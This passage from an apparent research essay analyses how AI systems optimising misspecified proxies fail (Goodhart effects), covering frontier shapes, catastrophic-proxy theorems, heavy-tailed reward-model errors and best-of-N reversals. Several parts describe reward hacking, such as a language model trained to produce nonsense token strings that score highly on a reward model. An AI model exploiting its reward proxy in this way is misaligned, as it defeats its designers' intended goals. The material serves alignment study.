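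The following example of such a proxy uses invented numbers. Let m be the number of meals as a fraction of a maximum of 200, and let t be satisfaction as a fraction of a maximum of 10, with m² + t² ≤ 1. If the owners value m + t, the best choice is about 141 meals at a satisfaction of 7.1, for a total of 1.41. Suppose the AI maximises m + 0.1t³ instead. This proxy rises whenever satisfaction rises, yet its maximum is 200 meals and no satisfaction, which the owners value at 1. The first improvements in satisfaction add so little to the cubed term that they never make up for the lost meals. A weighted sum with any positive weight on satisfaction would have its maximum at some satisfaction above zero on this frontier, because a little satisfaction requires giving up almost no meals.

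Including a coordinate in the proxy doesn't protect it unless the proxy also values it properly when it is scarce. In the care home with a budget of 400, the worst frontier point has 20 on one coordinate and 0 on the other three. Its total is 20 out of a possible 40, the same as if the designers had omitted three coordinates.

The guarantee that the AI ends on the frontier is therefore weak. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender also ended there, despite its missing coordinates. Reaching the frontier can also leave things worse than they are now. A care home that scores 9 on each of four coordinates has a total of 36, and a tradeoff proxy can reduce that total to 20.

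### When the outcome is the worst one possible

A frontier point that people dislike may still be far better than other feasible states. Corollary 6.1 gives the condition under which it can be the worst feasible state. The feasible set, including its boundary, must contain a state that cannot be compared with any other, meaning that no other state is either at least as high on every coordinate or at least as low on every coordinate. If another state were at least as low on every coordinate, people would like it even less, so the original state would not be the worst.

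Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a rhombus-shaped feasible region. One such region has corners at (0, 10), (6, 6), (10, 0) and (4, 4). Every other point is further right and lower than (0, 10), and further left and higher than (10, 0), so those two corners meet the condition. If people value x + 3y, the best state is (0, 10), worth 30, and the worst is (10, 0), worth 10. An AI that maximises 3x + y chooses (10, 0). If people instead valued x + y, the same AI would get them 10 out of a possible 12, and their worst state would be (4, 4).

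Cross and colleagues describe such regions as possible but not very natural. A rhombus like this one leaves no room for waste at its far corners. In the care home, staff can always squander the budget and leave every coordinate at 0, so every point on the frontier beats at least one feasible state. This is little comfort if people value the product of the coordinates, because a home with 20 on health and 0 on the rest is then worth exactly as much as the squandered one. (The corollary does not cover products, which stop increasing in one coordinate when another is at zero.)

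Cross and colleagues call the regions at the opposite extreme sturdy, meaning that no tradeoff proxy does any damage there. A rectangle is sturdy because one corner is best on every coordinate at once. They consider these regions just as unnatural, since real coordinates usually compete for something.

None of this shows how bad a typical error would be. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that training favours simple functions, but the probability of any given proxy can then be made as large or as small as one likes by changing the definition of simplicity. Estimating the typical error requires some assumption about the errors themselves and about the shape of the frontier.

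### Round and flat frontiers

Cross and colleagues mention a case in which people value 2a + b and the AI maximises a + 2b. How much value this error loses depends on the limit on a and b. The AI achieves 80% of the best possible value if the limit is a² + b² ≤ 1, but 50% if the limit is a + b ≤ 1.

On a round frontier, where the squares of the coordinates have a fixed sum, an AI that maximises a weighted sum sets each coordinate in proportion to its weight. Suppose the right weights are all equal, and each of the AI's weights has an independent relative error of typical size e. With many coordinates, the AI keeps about 1/√(1 + e²) of the best possible sum, which is 99.5% for errors of 10% and 89% for errors of 50%. This fraction doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so a designer can estimate a thousand weights as safely as fifty. Even a care-home AI that weights health ten times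 too heavily, and the others correctly, achieves 64% of the best total.

Wrong weights lose much more utility under a flat budget, which limits the sum of the coordinates rather than the sum of their squares. Suppose there are 100 coordinates and their sum can be at most 100. An AI that maximises a weighted sum puts the whole budget into the coordinate with the highest weight, even if that weight is 1.001 and all the others are 1. If true utility is the sum of the square roots of the coordinates, the best state has 1 on each coordinate and a utility of 100. The AI's state has a utility of √100, or 10, and the AI would need a budget a hundred times larger to reach 100.

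The forum post *When Goodharting is optimal* draws the same contrast between rounded and flat frontiers, but argues that going to an extreme is not always a mistake. In its example, a robot can earn one reward on a square to its left and another on a square to its right. It thinks the left reward is slightly more likely to be the true one, so it goes left and stays there forever. This is sensible if both rewards are linear, because moving between the squares wastes time. Similarly, people who valued the plain sum of the coordinates would lose nothing on the flat budget if the AI put everything into one. The post argues that people fear such outcomes because their values have diminishing returns, so twice as much friendship would not make up for a complete loss of fun. If the robot's rewards have even mildly diminishing returns and it discounts the future, it keeps returning to both squares.

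This suggests that the damage on the flat budget came from using a proxy in which the hundredth unit of a coordinate counted as much as the first, rather than from the slightly wrong weight. If y is the square root of each coordinate, true utility is the sum of the y's and the budget limits the sum of their squares, which is the round frontier again. An AI that maximised a weighted sum of square roots, with errors of 10% in the weights, would therefore keep 99.5% on the flat budget as well.

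Between these cases, the loss depends on how much of the diminishing returns the proxy captures. In the table, half of the 100 weights are 10% too high and half are 10% too low, and true utility is still the sum of square roots.

| Proxy's value for amount x | Underweighted coordinates | Overweighted coordinates | Share of best value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.5 (correct) | 0.80 | 1.20 | 99.5% |
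| x^0.9 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 90.7% |
| x^0.99 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 70.7% |

With a fully linear proxy, the share falls to 10% as soon as one weight is even slightly larger than the others. A reader commenting on *When Goodharting is optimal* warns that the exact shape of diminishing returns may be hard to infer, and that a wrong shape would lead to a milder version of the same problem. The table supports this, though the loss becomes severe only when the proxy is very nearly linear.

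### Why flat frontiers produce jumps

A region is strongly convex if the midpoint between any two of its points has room around it inside the region, in proportion to the square of the distance between them. Its boundary therefore curves everywhere. A flat budget is not strongly convex, because the midpoint of two frontier points is also on the frontier. Molinaro (2020), in *Curvature of Feasible Sets in Offline and Online Optimization*, connects this curvature to the stability of an optimiser's choices. On a strongly convex region, a small change in the weights moves the best point only a little, as long as the weights are not all close to zero.

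*Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) points out that on a region with flat faces, the best point generally jumps when the weights pass through a tie between corners. Away from ties, it may not move at all. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) notes that many wrong weights still lead to exactly the right choice. Suppose people value a weighted sum of three coordinates, with true weights of 5, 3 and 1, and the budget is flat. An AI with poor estimates of 4, 3.5 and 3 still spends everything on the first coordinate, as it should.

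Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, often has flat faces of this kind. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues describe a system's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. With finitely many situations and actions, the achievable frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so some corner is always optimal. As the proxy's weights turn away from the true ones, the behaviour that is optimal for the proxy stays at the same corner until the angle between the two sets of weights reaches a critical value, then jumps to a different corner.

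Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 simulations with proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of them, stronger optimisation first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Wrong weights on a flat-faced region therefore did not usually make further optimisation harmful. The remaining runs did not all end well, though, since a system can fall short of the best behaviour without ever getting worse.

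### Typical errors and unlucky ones

Gancarova and Todd (2011), in *A Robust Robust Optimization Result*, calculate the average loss from wrong weights for a feasible region of any shape. They measure the loss as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst feasible values, and the error in the weights by the angle α between the true and proxy weight vectors. A typical relative error of e corresponds to an angle with tangent e, so 10% is about 5.7 degrees and 50% is about 26.6 degrees. For a ball, the loss is (1 − cos α)/2, which is 0.25% for errors of 10% and 5.3% for errors of 50%.

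Gancarova and Todd prove that the same formula holds on average for every compact region, whether round or flat. In their set-up, the true weights are random, and the proxy's weights are the true ones plus a random disturbance. The true weights can equally be treated as a disturbed version of the proxy's. This disturbance is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and the AI chooses its state without knowing it, so on average it neither helps nor hurts, leaving cos α times the best possible value. The theorem concerns the ratio of the average loss to the average gap, which is not the same as the average of the fraction. Gancarova and Todd checked two standard test problems, using at least 10,000 random pairs of weights for each angle, and concluded that the formula should be a fair guide to the average fraction too.

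The loss can be far larger when both the error and the shape of the region are unfavorable. Gancarova and Todd consider regions that fit inside a ball of radius 1 and contain a ball of radius r. The worst such region has a long flat edge perpendicular to the proxy's direction, so all points on the edge score equally on the proxy and the AI may stop at the wrong end. With errors of 10%, the loss can reach 16% of the gap when r = 0.5 and 39% when r = 0.2. The latter is more than 150 times the average.

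Two assumptions limit what the average result implies about human values. The first is that weights are as likely to be negative as positive, whereas the weights on things people care about are all positive. Gancarova and Todd call this "a large caveat", but still think the theorem gives some support to the hope that wrong weights do little harm. The second is that true utility and the proxy are weighted sums of the same quantities. These quantities can be nonlinear, such as square roots of the underlying amounts, but the theorem doesn't cover a linear proxy for a sum of square roots, which was the combination that lost 90% of the value.

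### Curvature near the best state

For small errors there is a simpler way to estimate the loss, which also shows which coordinates need the most care. At a smooth peak, true utility has no slope in any direction in which the AI can move along the frontier. A small displacement therefore costs almost nothing, and the cost grows with its square. If dᵢ is the displacement in direction i, and kᵢ is the curvature of true utility in that direction (how sharply it bends downwards along the frontier), then

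loss ≈ ½(k₁d₁² + k₂d₂² + …).

The directions have to be chosen so that their effects do not interact. They are the eigenvectors of the matrix of second derivatives, and the curvatures are its eigenvalues with the sign reversed.

Suppose a round frontier has 100 coordinates and its best point has 10 on each, for a total of 1,000. The curvature along the frontier is 0.1 in every direction, so the loss is about ½ × 0.1 × the sum of the squared errors. If one coordinate falls from 10 to 0, the squared errors sum to 100 and the loss is about 5. If every coordinate is off by 1, they also sum to 100, so omitting one coordinate and misjudging every weight by 10% both leave a total of about 995. If the 10 points of error from the omitted coordinate are instead spread evenly, with each coordinate off by 0.1, the loss is only about 0.05. For a given total error, one large mistake is therefore much worse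 than many small ones.

Gancarova and Todd find a similar equivalence in a variant of their model where most of the weights are exactly right and the rest are replaced by random draws. Replacing about one weight in 200 causes the same average loss as disturbing every weight by 10%.

When curvatures differ, a few coordinates can account for most of the loss. If one direction has a curvature of 10 and the others have 0.1, a displacement of 1 in the first causes as much loss as a displacement of 10 in any other. If constraints let the AI move the world only in directions of low curvature, people will hardly notice its errors.

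How far an error moves the AI depends on the proxy's curvature, not on that of true utility. An error of size g in the proxy's slope moves the AI by about g/k, where k is the proxy's curvature in that direction. Even with wrong weights, the AI therefore stays close to the right state if the proxy is sharply curved, but it can end up far away if the proxy is nearly linear. In the example with square roots, the formula predicts that 10% errors move each coordinate by 0.2 under a square-root proxy and by 1 under x^0.9. The predicted losses are 0.5% and 12.5%, while the actual losses are 0.5% and 9.3%.

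The formula fails for x^0.99. It predicts a displacement of 10 for coordinates that start at 1 and cannot fall below 0, and a loss of 1,250% when the true loss is 29%. The formula can also underestimate the loss. In the earlier case where the AI lowers one omitted coordinate out of 100 to a floor of −5, it predicts a loss of about 6.7, but the true loss is 145.9 because the utility curve gets much steeper as the coordinate falls.

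The formula also fails if true utility has a kink at its peak. For example, if people judge the world only by its worst coordinate, then on the round frontier with 100 coordinates, errors of 10% in the weights reduce the value by about 10% instead of 0.5%, because the loss grows with the displacement rather than with its square.

Finally, the approximation holds only near a single peak. A proxy can closely match true utility there and still have a higher peak elsewhere, as happened at the railway junction where the AI rated a crash highest.

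## Coordinates measured well in ordinary cases and badly in extreme ones

A proxy that includes the right coordinates at the right weights can also have a false peak, because one of its measures stops working in unusual states. Suppose an AI learns to treat cancer from records of operations in which surgeons cut out tumours with a scalpel. Each operation gets a higher score the fewer cancer cells remain. In these records the score is a good measure of health, since patients with fewer cancer cells tend to live longer. The AI can now use a scalpel, use a laser that removes the tumour more completely, or dissolve the patient in acid. Acid gets the top score because it leaves no cancer cells, even though it kills the patient.

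An AI that avoided everything unfamiliar would rule out the acid but also the laser, so it could never do much better than the surgeons. To tell the two apart, it needs facts that the score leaves out. Patients with high scores usually survive for years, thank their surgeon and pay more tax, and these patterns hold after laser surgery but not after acid. But high-scoring patients also get dementia more often, because they live long enough to develop it. An AI that preserved every pattern in the records would therefore keep its patients' risk of dementia from falling. The patterns can also fail in extreme cases. Among ordinary patients, less pain goes with a better life, but a patient on enough drugs to never feel anything unpleasant is free of pain without having a better life.

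### The extremal argument, premise by premise

One example does not show that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values generally ends badly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about Yudkowsky's views, reconstructs the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for that claim. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The proxy and true utility correlate within a limited region of states.
2. Strong optimisation searches a far larger region.
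3. In the larger region the correlation breaks down, so a maximal proxy score is no evidence of high true utility.
4. The state the AI chooses is therefore, in expectation, no better than a random one.
5. A random state, such as a random arrangement of matter, is worth almost nothing.

Designers can usually make the first premise true by adjusting the proxy until it agrees with the judgements they have collected, but this guarantees very little about the output that scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. A model produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary output, the correlation between score and acceptability is 0.88. But the third output has the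 highest score and the lowest acceptability, well below the average of 0.74.

Whether the second premise is true depends on the system. Best-of-N, a common method, draws N answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest proxy score. It reaches only about the top 1/N of what the model would have produced anyway. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with N = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1%. Training on the proxy goes further. It pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). An AI that could rearrange the whole world would go much further than either.

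The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and Carlsmith notes that using it requires saying much more about "when and why" the correlation breaks down. As stated, the premise requires a particular kind of breakdown. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign Goodhart, the correlation among top scorers shrinks to zero while the expected value of the goal keeps rising, whereas the top-scoring output in the three-output example is worse than one drawn at random.

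Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, under strong optimisation, true utility plausibly falls by default as the proxy rises. They reason that every trained system departs somewhat from what its developers intended, and that the discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a milder outcome. They add that no one can locate the breaking point in advance. This last claim is well supported, but it does not establish the default, because ignorance about an error is no reason to expect the worst kind. One of the conditions for a milder outcome, a normally distributed error, is also not unusual, though the results need further assumptions about how the error relates to the goal.

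How serious the conclusion is depends on which options the random choice is drawn from. An AI that picks among a language model's answers using a score that carries no information returns an ordinary answer, which wastes computing power but leaves nobody worse off. If it uses such a score to pick among all possible arrangements of matter, it returns a random arrangement, which contains no people.

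Carlsmith also observes that the argument, as stated, applies however small the difference in values is. It would cover two people who disagree about whether a blissful simulated life is worth having, or one person before and after reading a book. He cites Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems with train lines that share a stretch of track and then end in opposite parts of the region. Different moralities agree about theft and charity because people built them to fit the same everyday cases. Carlsmith still thinks that many people, given total power, would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are tolerable even under strong optimisation, and the third premise must be supported with facts about the particular error.

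### How much agreement is enough

A designer might hope to avoid such facts by requiring very close agreement. Cross and colleagues ask how close the agreement must be to rule out a catastrophic proxy. A proxy is catastrophic if, whatever the optimiser, expected true utility falls to its lowest possible value as optimisation pressure grows.

In their finite framework, people and the AI both rate each state from 0 to 1, and a test guarantees that the ratings differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers worlds like the railway junction, where people rate no state as 1 and do not rate all states equally. In these worlds, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, and only the human ratings themselves can pass a stricter test. A network with 20 switches has more than a million states, so even a test that allows only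 one error per million states could pass a catastrophic proxy.

Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people rate some states as perfect and use at least three different ratings. In this case, the catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst one. The table shows the junction in both versions.

| Outcome | People's rating | Catastrophic proxy | People's rating, one perfect state | Catastrophic proxy |
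|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If the second proxy had left the perfect state at 1.0, the crash would only have tied with it, and some optimisers would have sent both trains straight on. With 30 perfect states out of 100, a catastrophic proxy therefore needs at least 31 errors. This protection comes from the ceiling on ratings, which stops the proxy from scoring a crash at 1.1. It is incomplete because a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities will choose the perfect state and the crash half the time each if they tie.

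The continuous framework describes the world by n numbers between 0 and 1. Both rating functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. Designers draw test states from any probability density and accept a proxy if the chance of a disagreement larger than α is below β. Theorem 5.1 states that a catastrophic proxy passes this test for every human value function and for all α and β between 0 and 1, however small. The proof adds a narrow spike to the human ratings at the worst state.

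Suppose the state of the world is a single number x between 0 and 1, and people rate each state at exactly x, so 0 is the worst state and 1 the best. The proxy is 0.99x almost everywhere, but very close to x = 0 it drops to 0 at x = 0.0005 and then climbs to 1 at x = 0. The proxy is within 0.01 of the human rating except where x is below 0.001, so a random test finds a larger disagreement less than once in a thousand tries. An optimiser at full strength still chooses x = 0, the worst state, because the proxy is highest there.

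Moderate optimisation of this proxy still does a lot of good. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with all states equally likely reaches an expected human rating of 0.99 at k = 100, because the spike is only slightly higher than the proxy's value at the best state and so narrow that a weak optimiser hardly ever lands on it. The expected rating falls to about 0.5 at k = 760 and about 0.01 at k = 1,200. A proxy with a spike a thousand times narrower would pass a test a thousand times stricter, but its expected rating would still fall to 0.5 at about k = 1,450. Stricter testing postpones the failure, and each further delay requires far more tests than the last.

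Limiting how steeply the proxy can change would help in this small world. If its rating could change by at most 2 per unit of x, it would differ from people's rating by more than 0.01 on a third of the line, and a few random tests would reveal the error. The same limit helps little in a world with 100 coordinates, where a bad region can stretch halfway along every coordinate and still fill only 1 part in 2^100 of the space. Uniformly random tests would hit it less than once in 10^30 tries. Testing the worst state directly would rule out a fully catastrophic proxy, but Cross and colleagues note that for every level above the minimum, some proxy would still take people down to that level.

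None of this makes the spike likely. Cross and colleagues call their construction "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people.

### Light and heavy tails

Other researchers treat the error as random and ask how often it is large. The measure is then M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is the error. In the first case, X is independent of G, and what happens at extreme scores depends on the tail of X, the part of its distribution that contains the very large values.

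In the simplest case, half of the AI's options are good (G = 1) and half are bad (G = 0). The table gives the probability that an option with a given score is good, under three error distributions. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides, and the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is heavy-tailed.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student t error |
|---|---|---|---|
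| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | about 100% | 73% | 51% |

A score of 100 requires an error of 99 from a good option or 100 from a bad one. Under a normal distribution, an error of 100 is far rarer than one of 99, so the option is almost certainly good. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the two errors are almost equally rare, so the AI learns almost nothing from the score. The Laplace distribution is the borderline case, where each additional unit of error lowers the probability by the same factor. Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any goal with upper and lower limits. As N grows, best-of-N approaches the best possible value with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors and returns to the average with heavy-tailed ones.

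In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study goals with no upper limit. Their Theorem 5 assumes that the goal has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it. Under these conditions, the expected goal among options that score above a threshold t approaches its average over all options as t grows. This failure is milder than the one in Cross and colleagues' theorems, since the AI ends up where it would have been without optimising. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail shrinks faster than any exponential, and there the expected goal rises without limit.

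Training methods often try to avoid extremes by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Kwa and colleagues show (Theorem 1) that this penalty can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. Changing it to score above 1,000 one time in a hundred raises its average score by about 15, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Changing it to score above a million one time in 100,000 raises the average by the same amount, at a divergence of only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, each change would give a divergence of about 10. A heavy-tailed model can therefore reach a very high average score while behaving almost exactly as before, with no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues add that this is only one family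 of high-scoring models, and training may well produce a different kind.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm. The weak law holds when the goal is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error is exponentially distributed. As optimisation increases, the goal's expected value rises to a plateau, which is about 0.99 when the average error is 0.01. If the error instead follows a power law, so that its density falls as a fixed power of its size, the strong law holds, and the goal's expected value rises and then falls back to the goal's average.

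During the decline, the measure correlates negatively with the goal among the top scorers. Suppose the density of the error falls as its fourth power and the AI considers only options that score above 10. Options with G = 0 need an error of at least 10 to qualify, and options with G = 1 need at least 9. Under this power law, errors above a threshold average 1.5 times the threshold, so the qualifying options with G = 0 have an average score of 15, while those with G = 1 average 13.5 + 1 = 14.5.

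The safe amount of selection depends heavily on whether the measure's errors follow a power law or a normal distribution. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough guide for power-law errors is that selecting less than the top 14% may backfire. With normal errors, their formula implies that selection can be as strict as about one option in 50 billion before the measure stops being informative among the selected options. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure keeps improving towards the top, because extreme scores then come from extremely good options.

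### One faulty measure in a hundred

A value specification adds up many measures, and one bad measure can make the total unreliable. Suppose true utility is the sum of 100 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The AI measures 99 of them with normally distributed errors that have the same standard deviation. The error on the last one follows the Student t distribution from the previous table, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Across ordinary states, the correlation between the total score and true utility is 0.70. It would be 0.71 if all 100 errors were normal, so a designer would hardly notice the difference.

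The next table gives the expected true utility of states that score above a threshold.

| Score above | All errors normal | One heavy-tailed error | Share of states above, with the heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 | 25 | 1 in 4,300 |
| 70 | 36 | 8 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 100 | 51 | 3 | 1 in 800,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 1.5 | 1 in 7 million |

Up to a score of about 50, high totals mostly come from many coordinates whose true and measured values are each a little above average. The 99 well-measured coordinates almost never produce a total of 100. The faulty measure produces a total that high in about one state in a million, so it accounts for nearly all such scores. The other measures are still as accurate as before, but they no longer affect which state the AI selects.

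More ordinary data will not reveal the problem unless there is a great deal of it. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores has almost no effect on best-of-N until N approaches 1/δ, so testing a finite set of outputs cannot guarantee that selection will keep helping when N is larger than that set. The example also assumes that the measure has no upper limit. If the AI capped the reading for each coordinate at 5, the faulty one could add no more than 5 to any total. But a cap causes its own problems where true values can be extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

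### When the error depends on the goal

In the cancer example, the error depends on the goal. The count of cancer cells is a misleading measure of health because the patient is dead. This kind of dependence can make the outcome worse than average, even with normally distributed errors.

Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on how good the option is, strong selection leads to the level of value with the largest spread, provided a single level has the largest. When bad options have the noisiest scores, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random once N is large enough. In one of their simulations, selection eventually failed even though the score ranked options with an accuracy of 0.83.

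Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when the reversal comes for questions with right and wrong answers. Let the scores of right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

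n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

Suppose right answers score one point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the formula gives a turning point of about 7 answers. At 1.25 it gives about 3,000, and at 1.2 about 270,000. The formula is only a leading-order approximation, but it shows that a breaking point is hard to locate because a small mistake about the spread of wrong answers changes the estimate by orders of magnitude.

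Optimization can also fail when the error is unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal has a standard normal distribution. The error is zero when the goal is outside the range from −1 to 1, and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is inside it. Very high scores come almost entirely from inside the range, so the expected goal cannot keep growing as the score rises. (They give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because a higher goal within the range still makes a high score more likely.) By their Theorem 6, the expected goal would grow without limit if the error were independent of the goal.

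El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The goal has no lower limit, and at every level of the goal the error averages zero and has the same variance. Only the shape of the error's distribution changes, with a heavier tail in worse states. They prove in Theorem 6 that the expected goal then falls without limit as selection gets stronger. A designer who checked only the error's average and variance at each level would miss the problem.

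The weight of the error's tail does not always decide the outcome, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi study a goal with a minimum of 0 and a power-law error that tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Once the score threshold is high, each tenfold increase in it cuts the expected goal by a factor of about 100 if the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x², and about 10,000 if it falls as 1/x⁴.

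### Where heavy tails might come from

An AI that changes its surroundings can create large errors that were absent when its designers tested it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer what they have already seen. The designers know the user's original taste but underestimate how quickly it changes. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction is 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured satisfaction has a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. The simulation's errors appear to be heavy-tailed, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not present this simple model as strong evidence about real recommenders.

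For language models, the closest thing to a measure of value is a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models. They used one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for unusual strings of text with high scores. If a model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Their Theorem 1 describes much larger gains relative to KL divergence. But they could search only a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores do not make the errors independent of quality. They suspect that dependence between errors and quality explains why other researchers have seen quality fall when optimising against reward models.

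A stronger search for high-scoring outputs can reveal a heavier tail in a reward model's scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a language model to find sequences of tokens (the units of text it processes) that a reward model would score highly, whether or not they made sense. With a standard KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal. The score from the targeted reward model kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. Because the second model is also a proxy, the experiment is better evidence about the tail than about true quality.

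Gui and colleagues looked for reversals under plain best-of-N selection in 65 combinations of tasks, language models and reward models. Failures in the upper tail were rare, and all of them were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they hid the question from one reward model and showed it only the answers. Accuracy then peaked at N = 4, compared with N = 64 when the question was visible, and fell about six percentage points by N = 256. The 65 combinations had only 32 answers per prompt, so they provide little evidence about the rarest answers that a stronger search would reach.

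## How small shortfalls on many coordinates add up

An AI may fall slightly short on every coordinate without failing badly on any. How much this matters depends on how the coordinates combine into true utility. Suppose there are 100 coordinates, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best level that coordinate could reach. The table compares three outcomes under three rules for combining the scores.

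| Outcome | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 coordinates at 1, one at 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| All 100 at 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

If total value is the average of the coordinates, one total failure lowers it as much as a hundred shortfalls of 1%. If it is the product, the single failure reduces it to zero, and the hundred small shortfalls lower it by about 63%, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. If it is the minimum, only the worst coordinate counts, so the single failure also reduces total value to zero, but the small shortfalls lower it by just 1%.

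When every shortfall is small, the product of the scores is roughly e^(−S), where S is the sum of the shortfalls. A hundred shortfalls of 1% and a thousand of 0.1% both give S = 1 and leave about 37% of the value. These losses are larger than those near the best state of a smooth frontier, where an AI that neglected one coordinate could put more resources into the others. Here no score can rise above 1, so extra resources for the other coordinates can't offset a shortfall.

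### What each rule assumes

Averages and weighted sums suit values in which each coordinate contributes the same amount whatever happens to the rest. Schwarz, in *Separability*, illustrates this condition with someone choosing a flat by size, location and rent. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of flats that differ in some attributes never depends on the attributes they have in common. A person who prefers a central 50 m² flat to a 40 m² flat at the beach when both cost £500, but prefers the beach flat when both cost £400, violates this condition. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with at least three attributes and a complete and transitive ranking, strong separability is the condition for a sum to represent the ranking, with a further technical condition for infinite sets of options.

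This theorem gives no reason to prefer the average to the product. As long as no score is 0, the product is also strongly separable, because its logarithm is the sum of the scores' logarithms. The geometric mean, here the hundredth root of the product, ranks all outcomes as the product does, but it gives the world with every coordinate at 0.99 a value of 0.99 instead of 0.37.

Choosing between these two numbers requires comparing gambles. Let a perfect world be worth 1 and a worthless one 0. If value is the product, a 40% chance of the perfect world and a 60% chance of the worthless one is better than the world of 0.99s for certain. If value is the geometric mean, the gamble is better only when the chance of the perfect world exceeds 99%. So anyone who thinks that many tiny shortfalls ruin a world must accept a large risk of a worthless world to remove them.

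Using the product also requires a true zero on each coordinate, a level so bad that nothing else is worth anything. Above zero, improvements multiply, so raising freedom from 0.5 to 1 doubles the value of a care home, and the gain is larger the better the home is otherwise. Using the minimum requires a common scale across coordinates, so that the residents' health can be called worse than the staff's honesty. It also implies that improving anything except the worst coordinate adds no value, which few people would accept for a care home. Yudkowsky's claim that losing one dimension of value can ruin a future fits the product or the minimum, but not an average of 100 scores between 0 and 1.

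Applied work adds up the values of separate attributes by default. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, call this sum the standard model, but they believe many analysts do not appreciate what it assumes about the strength of people's preferences. The sum excludes what Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, calls "organic unities", wholes worth more or less than the sum of their parts, which philosophers have long discussed. Schwarz defends the sum in *Is value additive?* but admits that it seems unpopular in both ethics and economics. One defence, in *Separability*, is that attributes whose values interact are not the things the person ultimately cares about. If happiness matters less in a world of clones, perhaps the basic coordinate is something like happiness in varied lives. This may rescue the sum, but an AI designer who added up happiness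 and variety as separate attributes would still have the wrong function.

### Futures with one flaw

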